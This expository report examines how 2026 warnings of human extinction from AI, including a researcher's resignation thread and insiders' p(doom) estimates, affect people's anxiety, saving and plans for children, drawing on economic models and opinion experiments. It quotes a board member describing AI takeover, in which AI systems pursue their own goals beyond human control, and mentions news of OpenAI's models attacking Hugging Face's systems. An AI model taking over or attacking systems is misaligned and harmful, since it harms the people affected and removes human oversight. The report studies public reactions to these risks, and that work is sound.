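# How warnings of human extinction from AI affect anxiety, sleep and decisions about having children

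## What the warnings say and how their effects are measured

Since 2023, researchers and executives at AI companies have told the public that the technology they are building could kill everyone. They are describing an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. An existential-risk warning is a public statement that such a catastrophe is likely enough to worry about, whether or not it includes a probability or a date. People who hear one may lose sleep, put off having a child or stop paying into a pension, or they may soon forget it. Few studies have measured how common each response is to AI warnings, so conclusions about their effects often rely on older research into fears of nuclear war and climate change, and into predictions that the world would end on a particular date.

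### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced his resignation in a thread on X. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", meaning AI that is far more capable than people at nearly everything and builds its own successors. He added, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030, and that many of them speak more guardedly to the press than in private. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares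 vested, so he gained nothing by talking up the company's value.

The resignation stood out because Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and stayed in the job, agreed with it. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that he thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Five days after the thread, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

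Newton gives 159 million views for Coxon's post by 10 September and 41 million for Hubinger's. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) said Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. The latest count, 169 million views for Coxon's post on 13 September, comes from a personal blog (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). For comparison, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 and roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026.

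The message was old. Hubinger had posted similar warnings for years, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Public anger over data centres had been building since the spring, and Lichtenberg attributes Coxon's sudden audience partly to this anger and partly to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep meeting it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claims.

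A view count doesn't measure how a post affects the people who see it. A columnist in Fortune (2026) describes a group chat of reporters, none of whom cover technology, in which a friend asked for her thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". She thought Coxon's post was more likely to create anxiety than change, because it was vague and gave readers little to act on. In psychologists' terms, she was describing a fear appeal (a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat) that gave readers little sense of efficacy (the belief that some action would reduce the threat and that one is able to take it). Coxon did urge his fellow researchers to call for different conditions at work, but the reporters in the chat were not in a position to do that.

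A warning two months later gave a nearer date. On 9 November Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by declaring "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano helped devise the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him at length. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth and that no person could stop them, and he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process or soon after. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He also told the audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident".

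A week later, he said on a podcast that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers race ahead without precautions. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

### What p(doom) measures

Insiders express judgements like these as p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These estimates span nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, at 99.9%, and the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky at more than 95%. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, regards any number as a wild guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

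The estimates vary partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are estimating different things. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the wording behind two of the best-known estimates, from Amodei and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and neither man was speaking strictly of extinction.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
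|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years |
| Paul Christiano | nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | within one year |
| Paul Christiano | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover, if development goes as fast as possible | within three years |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | no date |
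| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | no date |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | extinction or catastrophe, depending on the report | no date |

Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% shows how a warning's meaning can change as articles report it. Lichtenberg gives the estimate as the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe, while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives it as the chance of human extinction.

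The time span of a forecast matters as much as the event, especially to someone deciding about the next few years. Forecasts over different spans can be compared by their annual hazard, the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. With a constant annual hazard *h*, the risk over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A person who half-remembers a headline will recall "10%" from both Hubinger and Christiano, but Hubinger's 10% covers a decade, which comes to about 1% a year if spread evenly. Christiano's 10% is for the coming year alone, roughly ten times that rate, and his coin flip over three years would need about 21% a year. His two figures need not conflict, since he attaches the higher one to the fastest pace of development and places much of the risk beyond the first year.

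Surveys of AI researchers give a less dramatic picture than the list of famous names, but the answers vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2% and a middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. A journalist can therefore report either 5% or 16% from the same answers, and a campaigner can cite a different question from the survey. That question assumed that AI would come to outperform humans at every task, and 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

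The wording of a question also affects the answers. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey alongside Hubinger's figure. The typical researcher in that survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI in general, but 10% when the question specified humans losing control of AI as the cause. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Respondents were clearly not calculating their answers from a worked-out model.

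Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities, including himself, is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. A guess of 10% from someone who has spent years on the problem still shows that the person finds the danger serious, but a listener has no good reason to treat it as very different from 5% or 20%. According to Axios, researchers can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while people outside the field hear it the way a passenger would hear of a one-in-ten chance of a crash, as a reason to get off the plane.

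Some members of the public will ask a chatbot instead. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk points out that these answers probably reflect published polls and the models' training, and they may suggest a consensus that human experts have not reached.

### Belief, feeling, plans and behaviour

A warning can change what people believe, how they feel, what they say they plan to do, and what they do. Researchers measure belief by asking people for a probability or whether they agree with a statement. They measure feeling with ratings of worry, symptom questionnaires, or questions about sleep. They ask about plans in interviews and surveys, and track behaviour through records of births, savings or job changes, or through people's later reports. A change in one of these does not establish a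 change in the next.

A 32-year-old woman who plans to have a child within two years might read Hubinger's post and raise her estimate of the chance of extinction from almost nothing to 10%. She may feel little, because the number stays abstract, or she may sleep badly for a week without changing her plan. If an interviewer reaches her during that week, she might say she is no longer sure about having children, yet be pregnant a year later. If she still has no child at 35, the reason may be rent, a separation or infertility, although her answer to the interviewer would make AI look like the cause.

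In this report, *worry* means repeated thinking about something bad that might happen. It is ordinary and often short-lived, and the question "Are you worried about AI?" doesn't measure how often people worry or whether the worry harms them. *AI anxiety* means fear or unease about AI of any kind, including fear of extinction and fear for one's job, so someone may score high on an AI anxiety scale only because they expect to be laid off.

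*Clinical anxiety* is anxiety lasting and severe enough to impair daily life, as judged by diagnostic criteria rather than a single survey question. For generalised anxiety disorder, the American Psychiatric Association's manual requires excessive worry about several things, on more days than not for at least six months, along with marked distress or impairment and symptoms such as disturbed sleep. So nobody whose worry began with Coxon's thread could have qualified for the diagnosis by December 2026, though they could still have been suffering and needed help.

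*Fertility intention* is what a person says about having a child in future, as distinct from whether they go on to have one. A child conceived in the week after the September posts would be born around June 2027, so birth records cannot show before then whether the warnings led anyone to put off conceiving.

### What each kind of study can show

In an experiment, researchers assign people at random to read a warning or something else, so a later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce must come from the text. This is the best evidence of cause, but it usually covers only the effect of one message on answers given on a screen minutes after reading. The comparison group may also include people who have already seen the warning in Coxon's post. A survey of a representative sample can show how common a belief or worry is, but cannot by itself show what caused it.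 The results also depend heavily on who is sampled. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience's median estimate of that risk was about 50%, against 5% among the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap in part to who chose to attend. A case account, from a therapist or the person concerned, can show that a reaction occurs and how it develops from day to day, but not how many people share it, since those who cope well seldom become cases. In a prospective panel, researchers question the same people repeatedly, so they can compare earlier beliefs with later behaviour. Of these designs, only a panel would follow the woman of 32 from reading the post to having a child or not having one.

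Even a panel can give misleading results when other things change at the same time, as they did in 2026. In the weeks around Coxon's resignation, news outlets also covered an attack by OpenAI's models on the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Lichtenberg cites polls in which at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own area. Someone who grew more anxious about AI that September may have been reacting to any of this, or to a rumour of redundancies at work. To separate the causes, researchers would need to know what each person had seen and what each had felt before 8 September. If the panel started after that date, they can learn about those earlier feelings only by asking people to remember them.

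## How a risk of extinction could change a person's plans

Economists and psychologists have several theories of how people act when they doubt they have a future, and these theories give different predictions for someone who believes a warning of extinction from AI. She might stop saving or save more, and she might decide against having a child, put it off, or want one sooner.

### How the odds of survival change the value of a plan

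A benefit 30 years away is worth something to a person only if she is alive to receive it. In the simplest economic model, she multiplies its value by her chance of surviving until then. If she faces the same risk *h* of dying each year, she multiplies the value of a benefit *t* years away by (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

If the 32-year-old woman who plans to have a child accepts Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, she faces a risk of about 1.05% a year. If that risk continues for 30 years, a pension payment due at the end of that time should count for 73% as much in her plans as it would without the risk. The figure is 90% if the danger ends after ten years because researchers solve the problem or the fear proves mistaken. How long the danger lasts matters far more if the risk is 50% per decade, since the two figures are then about 13% and 50%.

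| Risk per decade | Annual hazard | Weight after 30 years if the hazard continues | Weight after 30 years if the danger ends after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05% | 73% | 90% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 12.5% | 50% |

A risk of extinction takes less value from plans that pay off early. If a woman would value each of the next 30 years with a child equally, an annual risk of 1.05% leaves 85% of the total expected value, and an annual risk of 6.7% leaves 41%. The risk therefore gives her a stronger reason to cut her pension than to forgo a child, at least if she counts only her own enjoyment and not how long the child can expect to live.

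In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) separate two hazards: *m*, the chance that a person dies in a given year, and *M*, the chance that humanity does. Someone who cares only about her own consumption gives next year a weight of (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*), so a percentage point of extinction risk counts the same as a percentage point of ordinary mortality. This changes if she cares about her descendants as much as herself. In a family where births exactly replace deaths, the weight becomes 1 − *M*, so her own risk of dying no longer affects it. In economists' terms, having children hedges against her death because they live on, but it cannot hedge against extinction, which would kill them too.

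This model uses the risk people believe they face, so a warning can change their behaviour whether or not it is accurate. Certainty about a date would affect plans differently from a yearly risk. Someone who was sure that the world would end in 2030 would give no weight to the years after that, but would not discount the earlier years for the risk of extinction.

For most people, a 1% yearly risk of extinction would add only a little to the impatience they already have, and its effect on their savings would be hard to detect. Growiec and Prettner note that economists usually assume people discount the future by around 5% a year, while experiments on individuals give an average nearer 33%. At 5% a year, a benefit 30 years away has 21% of the weight it would have today, and adding Hubinger's figure of 1% a year lowers that to 16%.

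People do seem to save and invest more when they expect to live longer. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) collect several examples in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. When AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In another Malawian study, researchers corrected the beliefs of people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live, and these people then invested more in crops and livestock. That experiment is the closest parallel to an AI warning because it changed people's beliefs without changing their actual chances of survival. However, all three examples concern a person's own death. Chow and colleagues found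 little research on dangers that a whole population shares, although a few economists have studied how saving varies with the fear of nuclear war.

### Why the same forecast could make people save more

Anyone who warns that AI could kill everyone also expects AI to become extremely powerful, and AI that powerful might instead make people rich. Chow and colleagues argue that this prospect should also reduce saving, since someone who expects to be far richer in 2040 has little reason to go without today. They allow for exceptions, such as when growth raises average incomes but leaves some households worse off. People may then save more, because an extra pound matters most to those with the least money.

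A worker who expects AI to take her job may have an extra reason to save, according to a model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025). In the model, AI replaces all human labour as soon as it arrives, and the wages workers used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household controls a share of this AI labour in proportion to (*k*/*K*)^λ, where *k* is the household's capital, *K* is the average household's capital and λ sets how strongly the share depends on wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share, and if λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets a 10% larger share. When λ is above 0, saving therefore earns the normal return on capital and also increases the household's share of future income from AI.

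At λ = 1, households initially save about 80% of everything the economy produces. At λ = 0, where only the prospect of growth affects them, they spend more than they earn for the first 5 to 12 years. Competition for wealth also raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to 10% or 16%, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival the households believe. No household gets ahead, because they all save at the same rate, and all would be better off if they could agree to stop competing.

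Maresca calls the 80% figure extreme, and it depends on strong assumptions: every household starts with the same wealth and beliefs about AI, nobody has debts or is too poor to save, nothing anyone does affects when AI arrives, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. An ordinary saver also might not be able to buy the protection she wanted. In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), some of the equity in AI companies is not available to the public, so listed AI shares only partly make up for what households lose when their share of the economy falls.

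Maresca also leaves out extinction. Including it would weaken the motive to save but not remove it, because wealth becomes worthless only if everyone dies. At a 10% chance of extinction, the advantage of being rich when AI arrives keeps nine-tenths of its expected value, and at 90% it keeps one-tenth. Two people who both believe Coxon's thread might therefore make opposite choices, with one emptying her pension and the other doubling her contributions.

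### Fear and the sense that something can be done

These models assume that people act on whatever probability they believe. Psychologists who study fear appeals have found that people also respond to whether they can do anything about the threat. The communication researcher Kim Witte built the extended parallel process model around this finding. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes how someone who hears a warning first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to affect her. If she thinks it trivial or irrelevant, she does nothing. Witte's example is radon, a gas that collects in houses and causes lung cancer. American officials urged most households to test for it, and the test was cheap, but few people felt threatened enough to do so.

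If the threat seems serious, a person then judges whether she can do anything effective about it. If her confidence that she can is stronger than her sense of threat, she tries to control the danger. Otherwise, she tries to control her fear, and may avoid the subject, play the danger down, or decide that the person warning her is trying to manipulate her. In either case, she reacts more strongly the greater the threat seems.

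People can switch abruptly from one kind of response to the other, at what Witte calls the critical point. More frightening messages produce more action until they reach that point, after which people give up. A reader who answered Hubinger's 10% by writing to her representative might stop reading about AI altogether when she hears Christiano's 50%, if she isn't also told something new she could do.

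Witte puts nuclear fallout and reactor accidents among the hazards that people find very threatening but feel they can do little about, and extinction from AI seems to belong with them for most people. After Chernobyl, European governments tried to reassure the public about their own reactors. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect them if one happened.

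Applying the model to AI raises two difficulties. Witte treats angry protest by people living near a reactor as a way of managing fear, but when only governments and companies can reduce a danger, protest may be the most useful thing an ordinary person can do. The evidence is also weaker for the model's account of avoidance than for its account of action. In *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021), a study of COVID-19, fear led to protective behaviour much as the model predicts, but more frightened people were no more likely to avoid the subject.

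The model's implications for having children depend on which threat a person has in mind. A woman who fears that her child would suffer or die in a catastrophe could decide against having one as a way of controlling that threat, since the decision is within her power and would prevent the harm. It would not serve that purpose for someone who thinks mainly about humanity, because forgoing a child does nothing to prevent extinction.

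Growiec and Prettner make a similar point about efficacy with an economic model. In it, a greater fear of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it, unless they believe the preventive measure will work. Such a measure would lower the risk that makes them impatient.

### Intolerance of uncertainty

Some people find it harder not to know whether something bad will happen than to know that it will. Psychologists call this intolerance of uncertainty, an idea that researchers in Quebec developed in the 1990s to explain chronic worry. People who have it strongly feel threatened by the uncertainty itself. They go over the possible outcomes, look for more information, ask others for reassurance and delay any decision that depends on the answer.

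Someone who worries that AI will cause human extinction can't get a definite answer, as she could from a biopsy result or a letter from an employer. Reading more will mostly turn up more disagreement among experts, so any relief she gets from checking soon fades and she checks again. A friend who also thinks the risk of extinction is 10% but copes better with uncertainty may think about it for an evening and sleep normally.

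Two people who think human extinction from AI is equally likely could differ greatly in distress, perhaps because one finds uncertainty harder to bear. People who score high on questionnaires about intolerance of uncertainty tend to worry more, but this doesn't establish that the intolerance causes the worry, since worry may itself make uncertainty harder to bear.

### Reminders of death and the wish for children

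Terror management theory gives a reason why fear of death might make people want children. Its proponents hold that people manage their terror of death by living up to the standards of a culture that will outlast them, which gives them a sense of symbolic immortality. A reminder of death should strengthen their attachment to whatever gives them that sense. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about dental pain. They then spend a few minutes on an unrelated task before the researchers measure their attitudes, often towards a critic of their country.

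Children are an obvious way of leaving something behind. *From the Grave to the Cradle* (Wisman and Goldenberg, 2005) reports four studies of whether reminders of death make people want more children. In the first three, men wanted more children after thinking about death, but women did not. In the fourth, women did too when the researchers had first drawn attention to ways of combining children with a career. Wisman and Goldenberg concluded that women had been protecting another source of meaning, their work.

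According to the theory, an AI warning should increase the wish for a child because it reminds people that they will die. But it also suggests that no child or culture will survive them, which could weaken that effect. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, report an experiment in which 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly coming to an end. On average, their later judgments of a critic of the United States and a woman arrested for prostitution were similar to those of people who had written about dental pain. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and the researchers did not ask about children.

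The usual death reminder did no better. Treger and colleagues ran five studies with standard methods and found no reliable effect on how people defended their culture. Many Labs 4, a larger replication across many laboratories, also failed to replicate the effect. The researchers who ran it wrote for the Center for Open Science that the field now needed a convincing demonstration of the basic effect, which they added may appear only in some political climates or around catastrophes.

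Part of the theory has held up better. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had 3,447 people in 11 countries complete the task and confirmed that writing about death brings death-related words to mind. The effect was stronger without a delay, although most supporters of the theory expect a delay to strengthen it. It is more doubtful that thinking about death changes people's values. An older meta-analysis put the average effect at a correlation of 0.35. After reviewing at least 643 studies, *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) concluded that some of the effects were real and many might be spurious, and advised researchers to plan for a correlation of 0.18. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) suggested that the review might be the end of the theory. Four experiments from 2005 are therefore a weak basis for predicting that anyone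 will want more children after an AI warning.

*Extrinsic and Existential Mortality Risk in Reproductive Decision-Making* (Gordon, 2021) reports a British survey that looked separately at personal danger and danger to the species. It questioned 297 adults aged 18 to 35 during the first summer of COVID-19. Those who knew someone who had died of the disease or been hospitalised with it gave an ideal family size about 0.4 children larger than the others did. Beliefs about climate change were not clearly linked to family size. This fits the idea that a death nearby affects people differently from an abstract threat to everyone, but only 49 respondents knew someone so badly affected, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

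Danger that is both personal and widespread can change people's plans for children in opposite ways. *Traditional supports and contemporary disrupters of high fertility desires in sub-Saharan Africa*, a review of research from the region, describes some people living through war who wanted no more children because they feared the future, and others who wanted more to replace those who had died.

### Postponing a birth and giving it up

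A person can respond to uncertainty by deciding to have a child later. An interviewer who asks only about the next two years can't distinguish this person from someone who has decided not to have a child at all, because both will answer "no."

Postponing a birth can be sensible because having a child is irreversible and a woman may learn more about the risk by waiting. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe over the next few years, *B* the value she places on having a child if it doesn't happen, and *L* how bad she thinks it would be to have had a child if it does. Having the child now is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. If she waits until the catastrophe has happened or the danger has passed, she avoids *L* but keeps only a fraction *f* of *B*, since she may have trouble conceiving and will have fewer years with the child. Waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*fB*, so it is the better choice when *pL* exceeds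 (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B*.

Suppose a 32-year-old woman would lose a tenth of *B* by waiting. At *p* = 10%, she is better off waiting if *L* is more than 0.9 times *B*. For a 39-year-old, who might lose half of *B* by waiting, *L* would have to be more than 4.5 times *B*. At *p* = 1%, even the 32-year-old is better off going ahead unless *L* is almost ten times *B*. The same warning could therefore persuade the 32-year-old to wait without changing the 39-year-old's plans.

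The calculation assumes that waiting will settle the question, and with AI it may not. If experts in 2029 still put the risk over the following decade at 10%, she will face the same choice with fewer fertile years left. She could postpone several times, each time reasonably, and end up without a child even though she never decided against having one. Someone who cannot bear uncertainty may also end up without a child, without calculating anything, because she is waiting for reassurance that nobody can give.

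A risk of extinction might also lead a couple to have a child sooner, if they mainly want time with a young child and think that waiting may leave them less of it. Gordon found no link between the age at which people wanted a first child and either their climate beliefs or their experience of COVID-19, so that survey gives no sign that people planned to have children later or sooner for those reasons.

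### What the theories predict after an AI warning

Each theory leads to a different expectation about how believing Hubinger's post would affect the 32-year-old's savings and her plans for a child. Some entries below apply a theory to decisions that its authors did not study.

| Theory | What her response depends on | Saving | Having a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival discounting | The size of the hazard and how long it lasts | Slightly less at 1% a year, much less at 7% | Little change at 1% a year, perhaps sooner |
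| Maresca's race for wealth | Whether wealth will decide who benefits from AI | More | Perhaps later, since a child costs money she wants to save |
| Extended parallel process model | Whether she sees a useful step she can take | No change if she avoids the subject | No change if she avoids the subject; possibly none if she sees childlessness as protecting a child |
| Intolerance of uncertainty | How well she copes with an open question | Reluctance to commit money for decades | Later, with the intention intact |
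| Terror management theory | Whether a child still seems to promise a legacy | No clear prediction | More wish for a child if she thinks of her own death, unclear if she thinks of everyone's |

Several of these theories can explain the same behaviour. If she changes nothing, she may have decided that a 1% risk a year is too small to matter, or she may be so frightened that she refuses to think about it. A researcher could tell these apart by asking whether she avoids news about AI. If she postpones having a child, a researcher could learn why by seeing what she does when the danger seems to recede. If she was waiting for information, she would then go ahead, but if she cannot tolerate uncertainty, she would probably find another reason to wait.

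## Experiments that expose people to AI warnings

Theories of how a warning might change someone's savings or family plans all assume that the person believes it. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether AI warnings change beliefs by giving people headlines, articles or a talk and asking for their opinions soon afterwards. These experiments show roughly how much one warning changes opinion, but they provide almost no evidence about fear, sleep or plans for children.

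### How far one warning moves opinion

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke to about 180 people at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

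Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after the talk, and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They took the main question, about the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and added an instruction to assume that companies go on developing AI largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The first poll had 129 respondents and the second had 113, and the answers of 89 people could be matched across the two.

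Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. The mean answer rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% if each range counts as its midpoint. The median overstates the change for most people because it can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers.

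The people who moved most were those who had heard least about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, estimates did not vary significantly with how much people knew, so the gap appeared during the evening. People who already knew the arguments had presumably taken them into account when they first answered. The fall among the experts is based on two people and could easily be due to chance.

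The share of the audience who felt "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among people who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had gained clarity. It could also be that newcomers became more confident because they had spent an hour with a persuasive speaker and had not yet heard his best critics' arguments.

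These figures can't show how the general public would respond, since the people who answered had chosen to spend an evening hearing why AI might cause human extinction. Someone who comes across the same claim on social media may dismiss it, or may be more shaken because it is new to them.

Kestin and Soares also had no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a talk on another subject and answered the same questions twice. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some people change their answer when they are asked the same question again, and some may have given a higher number because the speaker they had just applauded wanted them to. Forty people answered only the first poll. If they left because the talk failed to convince them, the results from the 89 who remained would make it look more persuasive than it was. The second poll came straight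 after the event, so nobody knows how long the new estimates lasted.

An experiment with written warnings is closer to how most people encounter them. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly wanted to know whether people think differently about AI when a text describes it in human terms, such as "thinking" or "deciding". They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned each person one of five reading packets. Four packets contained neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, with or without the human terms. The fifth, called "Doomsday", contained excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and serious social harms from AI, including a warning that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

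Hou and colleagues included the Doomsday packet as a check, because a null result for the human terms would mean little if even this packet failed to change anyone's opinion in one sitting. They excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 815 participants, 97 of whom had read the Doomsday packet.

The human terms made almost no difference, but reading the Doomsday packet left people with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a real change than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These are strong evidence that opinions changed, but they do not measure the size of the change.

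After reading the packet, people held users and developers about as responsible for AI's harms as before, and their overall view of whether AI will replace human workers barely changed. The evidence was too weak to show whether the packet affected their belief that humans might lose control of AI, which is the belief closest to fear of extinction.

Two features of the design make these results harder to interpret. Hou and colleagues judged the Doomsday packet by comparing its readers' answers before and after, although 718 people who had read something neutral could have served as a control group. They have published the data, so anyone can make that comparison. They also asked different questions about safety testing and loss of control before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If the later questions about safety testing happened to invite more pessimistic answers, confidence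 would seem to fall whatever people had read. The question about AI's effect on society doesn't have this problem, and the evidence of a change is strongest there.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics worry that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening sentences in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the articles would differ in content but not tone. Before answering questions, each participant saw five headlines about catastrophe, five about present harms, five about AI's benefits, or none.

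The catastrophe headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. That is roughly equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

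The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms. In the first, people who had read about catastrophe rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points out of five. The second provided the best evidence for the critics, because people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points out of ten. That difference was not quite statistically significant after correction, and the third and largest experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction.

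That only partly answers the critics, because much of their complaint is about how governments, journalists and funders divide their time and money. Asking people what they think after they read five headlines can't show that. For individual readers, though, the result is fairly reassuring, because thinking more about one danger did not make them think much less about another.

Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy organisations, argue that extinction messages have failed to produce sustained public action, and that concern rises when messages are about employment, relationships and mental health. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that extinction messages also raise concern, but only by a quarter of a point on a questionnaire, which is far short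 of a decision to join a campaign or cancel a pension.

### The missing trials of anxiety, sleep and plans

Two searches of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, found no randomised study that measured anxiety, mood, sleep or life plans after an AI warning. A psychology or medical journal may have published one that those searches would miss. Neither Kestin and Soares nor Hou and colleagues asked about any of these things. Hoes and Gilardi asked about "feelings toward AI" in their second experiment, but even intense dislike of AI need not affect sleep, and the main text of their article gives no results for that question.

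Such a trial would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either Coxon's thread or an article of similar length on another subject, then ask how they slept that night and how anxious they felt a week later. They could also ask about plans to have children after a week and again after a year.

*Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* reports a similar experiment on climate change, in which 932 young people were randomly assigned to a short negative video, a short positive one or a control group. The positive video improved answers to six of 11 questions about hope, and the negative video improved none. The groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree on individual questions about climate anxiety.

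This doesn't show that frightening videos are harmless. A trial with about 310 people in each group can easily miss a difference between the groups' averages of less than 0.2 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much individuals vary). Even if the average change is small, a few people may have become very distressed, and the trial won't reveal this unless the researchers check for it.

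Even research on environmental messages rarely measures worry. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a review of messages that stress health effects, found eight randomised trials that measured emotional reactions. Only two measured worry and two measured fear, too few for the reviewers to combine.

### Frightening messages about health and climate

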